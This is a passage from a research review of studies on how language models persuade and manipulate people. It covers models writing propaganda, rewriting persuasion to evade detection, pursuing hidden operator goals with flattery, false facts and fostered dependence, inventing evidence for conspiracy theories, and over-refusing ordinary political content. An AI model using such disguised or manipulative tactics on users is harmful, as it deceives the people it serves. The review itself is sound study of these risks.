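| Share classed as propaganda when the request was for neutral news | 0% | 14.4% | 24.5% |
| Loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving, compared with human propaganda | more | more | more |
| Appeals to fear, compared with human propaganda | about four times as many | no clear difference | about twice as many |
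| Name calling, compared with human propaganda | no clear difference | about a third as much | about half as much |

The models' propaganda was more emotional and patriotic than human propaganda, and two of the three models used fewer insults. GPT-4o used flag-waving about three times as often as human propagandists did.

Much of this difference may come from the request, which called for an extreme position and a passionate, urgent tone. Those instructions practically require loaded language and exaggeration, and the human propagandists were not given them. The tactic detector also makes mistakes that could inflate the counts. It marked a prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, and a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language.

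The models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (a small version with 8 billion parameters) date from 2024 and Mistral Small 3 from January 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. The experiment is better evidence that even small models could put well-known propaganda tactics into new wording, which is the second of the four levels of novelty.

Propagandists have used models of this generation. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) analyses articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or distorted stories through a network of sites made to look like news outlets. In a comparison of seven models, the Llama 3 family was the most likely source of the articles. Compared with the mainstream press, the articles were vaguer, gave opinion in place of reporting and cited few sources. These tactics are less conspicuous than flag-waving, perhaps because the articles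 had to pass as news. Jose and colleagues' detector would have missed the thin sourcing, which is not one of the six tactics it covers.

### Stronger and subtler versions

Propaganda is an extreme request, and people more often ask a model to make an existing text more convincing. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* tested this with 2,697 pairs, each a short text and its rewrite by GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral. Half the rewrites were meant to be more persuasive than the original and half less. Three people judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language.

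The judges' choices matched the instruction more often when the model was asked to tone a text down than when it was asked to strengthen one. For arguments from ChangeMyView, their choices were unrelated to the instruction to strengthen. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better.

When asked only to paraphrase, the models made persuasive texts less persuasive. Judges who compared Llama 3's plain paraphrases with the originals rated the originals more persuasive, by an average of 1.13 points on a scale that ran up to 3. The effect depended on the role the model was given. When told to write as a tabloid journalist, Llama 3 tended to make texts more persuasive even if asked only to paraphrase. When told to write as a right-wing politician, it used more persuasive language the more extreme the politician was. The results for these roles came from a scoring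 model trained on the judges' choices.

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger collection, Persuaficial, of about 65,000 texts in English, German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian. Four models worked from persuasive texts written by people. The English texts came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and ChangeMyView. The models paraphrased each text, rewrote it to be more persuasive, rewrote it to make the persuasion harder to notice, and wrote a new text from a one-sentence summary.

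Modzelewski and colleagues then tested whether models could detect the persuasion. Their score is 1 when a detector finds every persuasive text and raises no false alarms. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 for the human texts and 0.90 for texts that models wrote from a summary, but only 0.40 for the subtle rewrites. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell less, from 0.76 on the human texts to 0.65 on the subtle rewrites. The pattern was the same in the other languages.

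The fall probably happened because the models hid the persuasion rather than removing it. In a check of 400 English texts, two annotators agreed about 98% of the time that the text was persuasive and followed its instruction. The subtle rewrites disguised persuasion partly through grammar, using "might" more often than the human originals and relying more on plain statements. The stronger rewrites had more words like "best" and "worst", and the texts written from a summary had more commands. Whatever the request, the models generally used more varied vocabulary and repeated fewer words than people did. Modzelewski and colleagues did not try to separate the models' habits of persuasion from their general writing habits.

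The rewriting instructions were to keep the content the same, so the subtle versions are mostly old appeals in new wording. Even without a new tactic, the practical danger can grow, because readers may also find a disguised appeal harder to recognise.

### Different tactics for women and men

A model's tactics can also vary with the reader. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, tested whether 13 models write differently to women and men. They used pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender, such as requests for a message asking a female or male coworker to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o then compared the two answers on 19 categories, including Aristotle's three means of persuasion, Cialdini's six principles and tones such as polite or playful.

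All 13 models followed the same stereotype. Their texts for women were more emotional, affectionate and polite, while those for men were more direct and relied more on logic. Asked to invite a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 described it as a game-changer for their careers when writing to a brother and as a great way to spend quality time together when writing to a sister.

Two checks supported GPT-4o's comparisons. Human annotators noticed the same differences, and the results barely changed when Pauli and colleagues replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in Llama 3.3's answers with neutral ones. The pattern also appeared in 15 other languages, though only GPT-5 mini was tested in them. The size of the difference did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages.

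Choosing documented tactics for a particular reader belongs to the third level of novelty, but this example is crude because the models adjusted to only one fact about the reader. Nobody measured whether the adjustment made the messages more convincing. The stereotype almost certainly comes from human writing, although Pauli and colleagues did not test where the models learned it. Some of the research they cite describes how women and men are taught to speak, not what persuades them. The models may therefore have learned how people expect women to sound and used that style when writing to women.

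### Refusals

GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the propaganda request that Jose and colleagues used. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after GPT-4, complied. It wrote propaganda 99% of the time even with a standing instruction not to.

More recent models can be just as willing. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), researchers asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times and Claude Opus 5 three times. The other eight models, including GPT-5.5, never refused. A single false post may look more innocent than an openly propagandistic article, so these rates don't show that the same models would also write such articles.

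Whether a model refuses to write a fallacy can depend more on how the request is framed than on its subject. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models for fallacious replies to 80 claims, framing the requests in seven ways. Averaged over four models, the refusal rate for each claim was between 19.3% and 30.3%. Refusal rates varied much more between framings, some of which led to almost no refusals. Claude often refused to write personal attacks but agreed to write whataboutism and red herrings (irrelevant distractions). Only the requests for personal attacks named an opponent, who was fictional, so Claude may have been reacting to the name rather than the tactic.

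*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 17 models from 8 providers on content for influence campaigns and on harmless political claims, and found that many of the safer models declined political content in general. In a study by Pauli and colleagues, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote all the personal messages but refused so many of the political arguments that the researchers left these models out of the political comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 also refused 35% of requests in which the user admitted to pretending about the reason for the message. A high refusal rate is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the tactics, since the model may only be avoiding a subject or responding to a stated motive.

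Developers can also train a model to write less propaganda. Jose and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1, using pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propagandistic and one neutral. They compared three post-training methods and tested each on 250 theses that were not in the training data.

| Training of Llama 3.1 | Share classed as propaganda | Tactics per article |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
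| Preference training (DPO) | 28% | 5.3 |
| Training on neutral examples (SFT) | 14% | 5.7 |
| Examples and preferences combined (ORPO) | 10% | 1.8 |

The test request was not in the training data either, so the models had learned more than how to respond to one particular wording. But it was a single request, and the results of *DeflectBench* suggest that the rates would differ with other wording. The extra training probably changed how the models respond to such requests without erasing what they had learned about the tactics.

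### A hidden goal

In some conversations, the company running the chatbot asks for persuasion, but the user does not. For instance, a shop could tell its assistant to steer customers towards the more expensive plan. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios with a hidden goal. The scenarios covered shopping, life choices, emotional support, public controversies and decisions where the rules were unclear. Each model received the goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then chose how to pursue the goal. GPT-4o played the user for four turns.

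GPT-4o also judged the conversations, scoring each from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics, based on the model's replies and a private plan that the model wrote before each reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest totals, averaging more than 30 out of 150. The most common tactics were excessive empathy or flattery, pretending to share the user's aims, and posing as neutral while steering the conversation.

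The tactics also tended to appear in a certain order. Early in a conversation, models blurred the issue or blamed the user's attitude for the problem. False facts and false authority were most common in the middle. Attempts to make the user dependent, and hints at terrible consequences, came mainly near the end. All of these tactics are documented, but the instructions did not specify an order, so the order came from the models.

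The scores are probably too high. Yue and colleagues told the judge not to give zeros lightly and to find as many tactics as it could, and they counted even one unnecessary sentence of sympathy as possible manipulation. Human annotators' scores for 1,680 of the conversations correlated only moderately with the judge's, at 0.459. The simulated user gave in more when the manipulation score was higher, but this is weak evidence about people because the user was a model and the same judge assigned both scores.

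Even with such a strict judge, two tactics never appeared in 13,000 conversations: sticking to a conclusion after the user had exposed an error in it, and flatly denying the user's own experience. Yue and colleagues think post-training penalises such open hostility and leaves subtler tactics in place. The models may also have had few chances to use the first tactic, because it requires the simulated user to catch a mistake.

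Yue and colleagues also varied the instructions for two of the models. DeepSeek-V3.2 relied less on dependence and emotional threats when told to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, and more when given an extra goal, such as prolonging the conversation. For GPT-5.4, neither change made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for the same kinds of tactics in conversations with no goal to persuade. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on simple explanations, mental health, marketing and politics, and turned each into a one-sentence question. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 answered the questions. A model also played the user, in one of 15 styles such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. They ran each combination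 of question, model and style with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each of the assistant's turns with up to three tactics from Zeng and colleagues' catalogue of 40. Although the assistant was not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of its 7,657 turns contained at least one tactic. Gemini also labelled 372 popular human comments on the original posts, and 63.4% of them contained at least one.

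| Tactic | Human replies | Models, no instruction to persuade | Models told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 22.6% | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| Framing (presenting the matter in a particular light) | 4.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% |
| Reflective thinking (prompting users to examine their own reasons) | 2.7% | 21.3% | 3.7% |

Some of the figures for framing and reflective thinking are calculated from the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.

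The models used 35 of the 40 tactics, and the human commenters used 27. Threats appeared only in the human replies, and time pressure was rare or absent in the models' answers. People also appealed more often than the models to negative emotions (by 10.3 percentage points) and to the experience of non-experts (by 7.8 points).

The subject of the conversation affected the mix of tactics much more than the user's style did. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the models' turns contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence than average, GPT-5 used more framing, and Qwen3 used more positive emotion and affirmation.

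When told to persuade, the models mostly used the same tactics as before, but more often. The exception was reflective thinking, which nearly disappeared. Models apparently stop inviting readers to think an issue through when they write to persuade, even though their arguments still look logical.

Modzelewski and colleagues found that persuasion was much harder to detect when a model was asked to hide it, and a propagandist can easily ask for that. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that the contrast with human writing could make model-written misinformation easy to detect, which may be true when the request is simple.

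### Persuasion or explanation?

A label that applies to 99.96% of a model's turns probably covers ordinary explanation as well as persuasion. Logical appeal was most common, at 82%, in conversations that began on the forum for simple explanations. The instructions to Gemini include a passage about how nicotine patches wean the body off nicotine as an example of logical appeal, on the grounds that the speaker explains the reasoning step by step. Someone who only wanted to know how patches work would get much the same answer.

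Under the broad definition, giving someone facts and reasons can count as persuasion, but only if it is an attempt to change what they believe or do. El-Sayed and colleagues class this as rational persuasion. When someone asks why gluten intolerance seems more common than it used to be, a good answer changes what they believe only in the way that any information does. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a message containing one of these tactics is not necessarily persuasive.

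The labels are also unreliable. In a test against two experts, Gemini's precision was 58.3%, so roughly four in ten of its labels matched neither expert. For Reddit comments, its precision was 60.8%. Differences in length may matter as well, because models tend to write long answers, which give the labeller more to find than a one-line joke on Reddit does.

The comparison between models and people is more useful than the total because both sets of replies were labelled in nearly the same way. Even so, the gap in logical appeal may be mostly because models explain more. The absence of threats is harder to attribute to a loose label, since nobody would mistake a threat for a plain explanation.

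A simple check would be to label texts with no obvious persuasive purpose, such as encyclopedia articles and washing-machine manuals. If logical appeal turned up in most of them, the label would be measuring explanation. Researchers could also count manipulative tactics separately, as Akbulut and colleagues did in their experiments with people.

### Imitation and post-training

None of the five models used roughly the same mix of tactics as people giving advice on Reddit, which suggests that the models weren't simply imitating them. Qwen3's mix was the closest to theirs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was the furthest away.

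In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) found a similar gap in arguments. They had three older models, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, reply to political and social posts on ChangeMyView, and compared the replies with human ones that had earned a delta for changing the poster's mind. They used automatic classifiers to detect nine social signals, such as conveying knowledge, offering support or expressing conflict. Nearly every model reply expressed trust in the other person, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". In the successful human replies, trust was the second rarest of the nine signals. The model replies also contained more signals, up to six each, while most human comments had one or none.

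These three models wrote in a style of their own, though a model trained on ChangeMyView could in principle have learned to write like the people who earned deltas.

But this gap does not rule out imitation, because Reddit is only a small part of what models learn from. In the web corpus that Myntti and colleagues sorted, wikis and information sites have more than twice as much text as all discussion forums together. A one-sentence question also looks more like the start of a help page than a Reddit post, and help pages are full of reasons and evidence. Developers' quality filters tend to favour such pages. A model that answers with logical appeals may therefore be imitating a different part of the corpus. A request for propaganda likewise leads it to imitate the parts with loaded language and flag-waving.

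Post-training probably explains some of the gap too. The best evidence is Jose and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1, in which extra training cut the number of propaganda tactics per article from 24.1 to 1.8 with no change to the original training corpus. Post-training can therefore greatly change a model's mix of tactics, but the experiment doesn't show that developers' own post-training caused the differences from Reddit.

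The other evidence is indirect. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that models from different developers have different habits, but those developers may also use different training corpora. In Yue and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 scored lower on manipulation than four models of similar general ability. The researchers suggest that its post-training or safety constraints may explain this. Dönmez and Falenska attribute the understanding tone to training on human preferences. This is plausible, since people choosing between two answers may well prefer the more agreeable one.

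Some human tactics also make little sense for a chatbot. It has no relative whose recovery it can cite as evidence for a treatment, and it cannot threaten to end a friendship. Even a model that learned these tactics from Reddit would have few honest uses for them, and developers have good reason to discourage dishonest uses.

The direct test would be to give a model the same questions before and after its post-training. None of these studies did so, but the Allen Institute's OLMo models would be good candidates because their training data are public. Before post-training, a model only continues text, so researchers would have to present each question as the start of a web page, once as a forum thread and once as a help page. If the forum version produced threats and personal stories about as often as Reddit does, and the finished assistant produced none, post-training would be the likely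 cause of the difference. If the help-page version already favoured logical appeals, the assistant's style would probably come more from the training corpus.

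## Whether the tactics change minds when a model uses them

Labels show which tactics a model uses, but not whether they work. One test is to give one copy of a model only a goal, such as winning support for a higher minimum wage, and another copy the same goal plus a tactic to use. If the second copy changes more minds, naming the tactic helped. If it doesn't, the tactic may not work, or the first copy may already have been using it.

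Across several experiments, telling a model to use a particular tactic often adds little to its persuasiveness, but telling it to supply plenty of information reliably makes it better at changing political opinions.

### Eight prompts and 707 issues

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for fixed positions on 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

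Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven drew on research into persuasion:

- **Information:** supply plenty of facts and evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the listener's own moral values.
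- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the listener's views before arguing.
- **Debate:** combine rhetorical devices found in British parliamentary debates.
- **Mega:** use any, all or none of the above.

The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the information prompt moved them by 10.6. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, although earlier research on human persuaders had supported both. The format may have hurt deep canvassing, because a model that spends several of its ten turns asking questions has fewer left for arguments.

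To see why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across all conditions, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

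The experiment is good evidence that the information prompt makes a model more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and asking for facts may also make a model's replies longer or more confident. The correlation between claim density and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but the 95% interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

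### Model size, personal details and further training

The same experiments tested other ways to make a model more persuasive. The accepted manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the starting point for each gain.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the basic one | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
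| Personal details about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| A reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |

The figure for computing power is projected from the trend across all the models. The trend was clear among open models that had all received the same post-training, but not among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that difference to OpenAI's post-training, whose details are not public.

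Giving models personal details about participants helped very little. Some models saw the participant's first rating and reasons, while others also had details such as age, gender and party. No method of using this information added more than one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against the idea that models are persuasive because they find the right combination of tactics for each person. The "mega" prompt, which let models choose among tactics as the conversation developed, did worse than the plain request for information.

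Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of further training for persuasion. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this produced no reliable gain. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected one.

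The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It did not change the Llama model, but selected from replies the model could already write. Among the open models, the selected replies contained only about 1.2 more factual claims per conversation. The gain may therefore not have come from a new tactic.

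Conversation was also more persuasive than a static message. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction in their smaller studies. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

### The cost in accuracy

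A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the 466,769 factual claims from the experiments, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when models had to supply more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

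The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points. They produced about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

The false claims may be a by-product of asking models for so many claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

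### Facts in election campaigns

Models also rely on facts when they choose their own tactics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report conversations in which models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election. They found that the conversations changed voters' preferences more than video adverts typically do.

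Researchers labelled the models' messages for 27 tactics. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals, explicit calls to vote and attempts to answer objections in advance were rarer and less persuasive. The models' factual claims were not always true, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made inaccurate claims more often.

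These results are correlational because the models chose their own tactics, and a model may use more facts with people who are already receptive. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the information prompt at random, which rules out that explanation for the prompt's effect, so the two studies together make a stronger case than either alone. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Voters in a real campaign might not stay for the conversation.

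Another possible explanation is that people believe facts from a chatbot because they think machines are objective. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another unfounded belief. A model argued against the belief with facts and evidence, and the researchers introduced it as either an AI or a human expert. The arguments reduced belief about equally in both cases.

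### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test than political issues of whether information has to be true to persuade people, because there is usually some true evidence for either side of a political issue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

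| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The changes are in points on a 100-point scale. There was no control group, but similar earlier experiments found almost no change after a conversation about something else.

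A conversation full of apparent facts could therefore move people towards a false belief about as far as it could move them away from it. Participants in the first two experiments rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative. But a higher share of false claims did not always make a model more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share when arguing for the theories and the smallest effect of the three newer models in the table.

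Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for a theory by about two-thirds, while its arguments against one worked roughly as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still persuade people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which the Institute for Propaganda Analysis called card stacking in 1937.

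This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that the Llama model was no more persuasive when it made things up. One explanation is that political positions have plenty of true support, so invented claims add little. There is much less true support for the claim that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals, so a model that has to be accurate soon runs out of evidence to present.

When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the persuasion, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

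### Hidden goals with and without tactics

Supplying information can be rational persuasion if the information is true and fairly chosen. Two studies looked at tactics that are manipulative by design. In the smaller one, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap fitness tracker with an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

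GPT-4o had one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told it to help the participant. The second gave it the hidden goal of steering the participant towards a particular harmful option. The third gave it the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

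| Decisions | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral prompt and 62.3% with the hidden goal. In both sets of figures, the hidden goal did a lot of harm, and adding the list of tactics did not increase it. The list may have made the manipulation more obvious. In comments on their purchases, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when GPT-4o had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the goal.

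With about 39 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The prompt that gave GPT-4o a hidden goal but no list of tactics also told it to consider the participant's emotions and personality weaknesses before choosing how to respond. GPT-4o may well have chosen manipulative tactics without the list, as other models did in Yue and colleagues' simulated conversations.

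### Propensity and efficacy

The larger study, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) from how much people change after talking with it (efficacy). Its roughly 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model when it was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The rest read a set of cards with arguments for one side.

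Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people strengthened an existing view, switched sides, agreed to an action such as signing a petition, or committed money. They compared the conversations with the cards, which were one-sided and persuasive. "No effect" therefore means that Gemini did no better than the cards, which may still have changed people's minds.

In the policy conversations, another model searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when it did not. Despite this difference, neither prompt was significantly better than the other, though both beat the cards on three of the four outcomes.

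The results were less clear for money and health. Telling the model to manipulate people made them more likely to strengthen their existing view of an investment and to switch sides on a supplement. It isn't clear that the eight tactics caused these changes, because Akbulut and colleagues counted them only in the policy conversations. Only the model with the plain goal was also told not to deceive, so looser standards of honesty might explain the changes.

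Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the other experiments on persuasion by models took place in the UK or North America, so their estimates may not apply elsewhere.

### Fear and guilt

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics correlated with successful persuasion. People were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other people. These correlations are exploratory. The researchers revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested.

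Guilt has a similar record when humans use it. In the 1,017 charity conversations that *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* analyses, 32.7% of people donated when the persuader tried to induce guilt, compared with 56.0% in the other conversations. The gap was about the same size when two other models labelled the conversations, although all three models agreed on only 16 of the conversations that contained guilt. When the persuader used reciprocity, such as offering to match the donation, 72.2% of people donated, compared with 52.2% otherwise.

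Neither study shows that guilt makes people less likely to agree. A persuader may turn to guilt because the other person is already refusing, and offer to match a donation because the other person has already agreed. In the donation conversations, guilt still predicted fewer donations after the researchers adjusted for how positive and interested the other person sounded. But they measured this in the same conversation, so it may partly reflect what the persuader said.

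A better test would instruct some models to use guilt and others to avoid it. An experiment on petitions comes fairly close to this.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked whether the prompts that change opinions also get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address on the petition's website. In the first experiment, people the models tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that discussed a neutral subject. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

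The second experiment compared eight prompts, each based on published research. Some of the most and least successful were:

| Prompt | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| All the tactics, for the model to choose from | 23.7 |
| Plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Supply information about the issue | 16.2 |

Prompting the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition and the worst for getting signatures. The effect on support had no clear relationship with the effect on signing, either across the eight prompts or across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment. People's reports of how much they had learned closely matched the changes in support, but not the changes in signing.

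The likely reason is that the two effects happened in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did. Someone who already wants to save the trees may not need more facts, and may only need to be asked and have the form in front of them. The third prompt in the table is related to foot-in-the-door, and the researchers cite Freedman and Fraser's experiments as one of its sources.

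Another of the eight prompts told the model to have people imagine how they would regret not acting. It also produced more signatures than the neutral conversation. Because regret is similar to guilt, this result makes it less likely that guilt drives people away, but the experiment did not test guilt directly.

Comparisons between the eight prompts are limited because all of them worked and only 7.5 points separated the best from the worst. With so few prompts, the experiment could also have missed a moderate relationship between opinions and signatures. The second experiment did not include a model given only a goal, so it cannot show that any of the tactics improved on the model's own choice. The participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition is easier than changing a diet or getting vaccinated.

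Costello and colleagues found another gap between belief and action. In their fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. When the model argued against the theory, the share who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the model argued for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, with no statistically significant increase, though average beliefs had moved about equally far in both directions. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe, since a false post can damage their reputation.

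In Akbulut and colleagues' study, Indian participants were more likely than others to commit to an action on policy and health, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Measuring only opinions can therefore be a poor way to predict what people will do.

### Do the tactics matter?

These results can be read to mean that tactics matter little. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, a model told only to be persuasive was almost four-fifths as persuasive as one given the best prompt. Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics added nothing, and neither did the extra manipulation in Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations. In the donation conversations, the broad categories of tactic a persuader used explained very little of the variation in who gave.

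The other reading is that supplying information is itself a documented tactic, and the one that works best. Aristotle counted reasoning as a means of persuasion, and Zeng and colleagues list logical appeal in their catalogue. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took their information prompt from published research on political persuasion, as they did their prompts for moral reframing and deep canvassing.

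For opinions, the second reading is more convincing, because a model given only a goal still uses tactics. Poungpeth and colleagues found logical appeals in most of the models' turns even when nobody had asked for persuasion. If the basic prompt already produces plenty of reasons and evidence, comparing it with the information prompt measures only the benefit of asking for more, which could be much smaller than the benefit of the tactic itself.

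Removing a tactic is a more informative test of whether it changes minds. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to stop inventing evidence, it became much less able to promote conspiracy theories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' lead over skilled people to the amount of information the models supply.

"Information", however, is a broad label that can cover a fair summary of the evidence, a misleading selection or an invented statistic. Almost any argument contains some, so the claim that information works would mean little if it applied to every successful message. A more precise version is that conversations with a higher claim density, meaning more checkable claims, will persuade more people. This prediction held for political opinions but not for petitions.

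The first reading fits the evidence on actions better. Eight quite different prompts all produced many more signatures, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people into the conversation may matter more than choosing the right tactic. The evidence on manipulative tactics is too mixed to favour either reading, because the clearest null results come from a small study and from one of three subject areas in a large study.

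Tactics that people had already described could explain all of these effects. But the experiments were not designed to find new tactics, since they gave models known ones or labelled their messages using existing lists. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' data, claim density explained less than half of the variation between conditions. The rest might be due to tone, structure or other documented tactics, or to something that no list includes.

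## Models compared with skilled human persuaders

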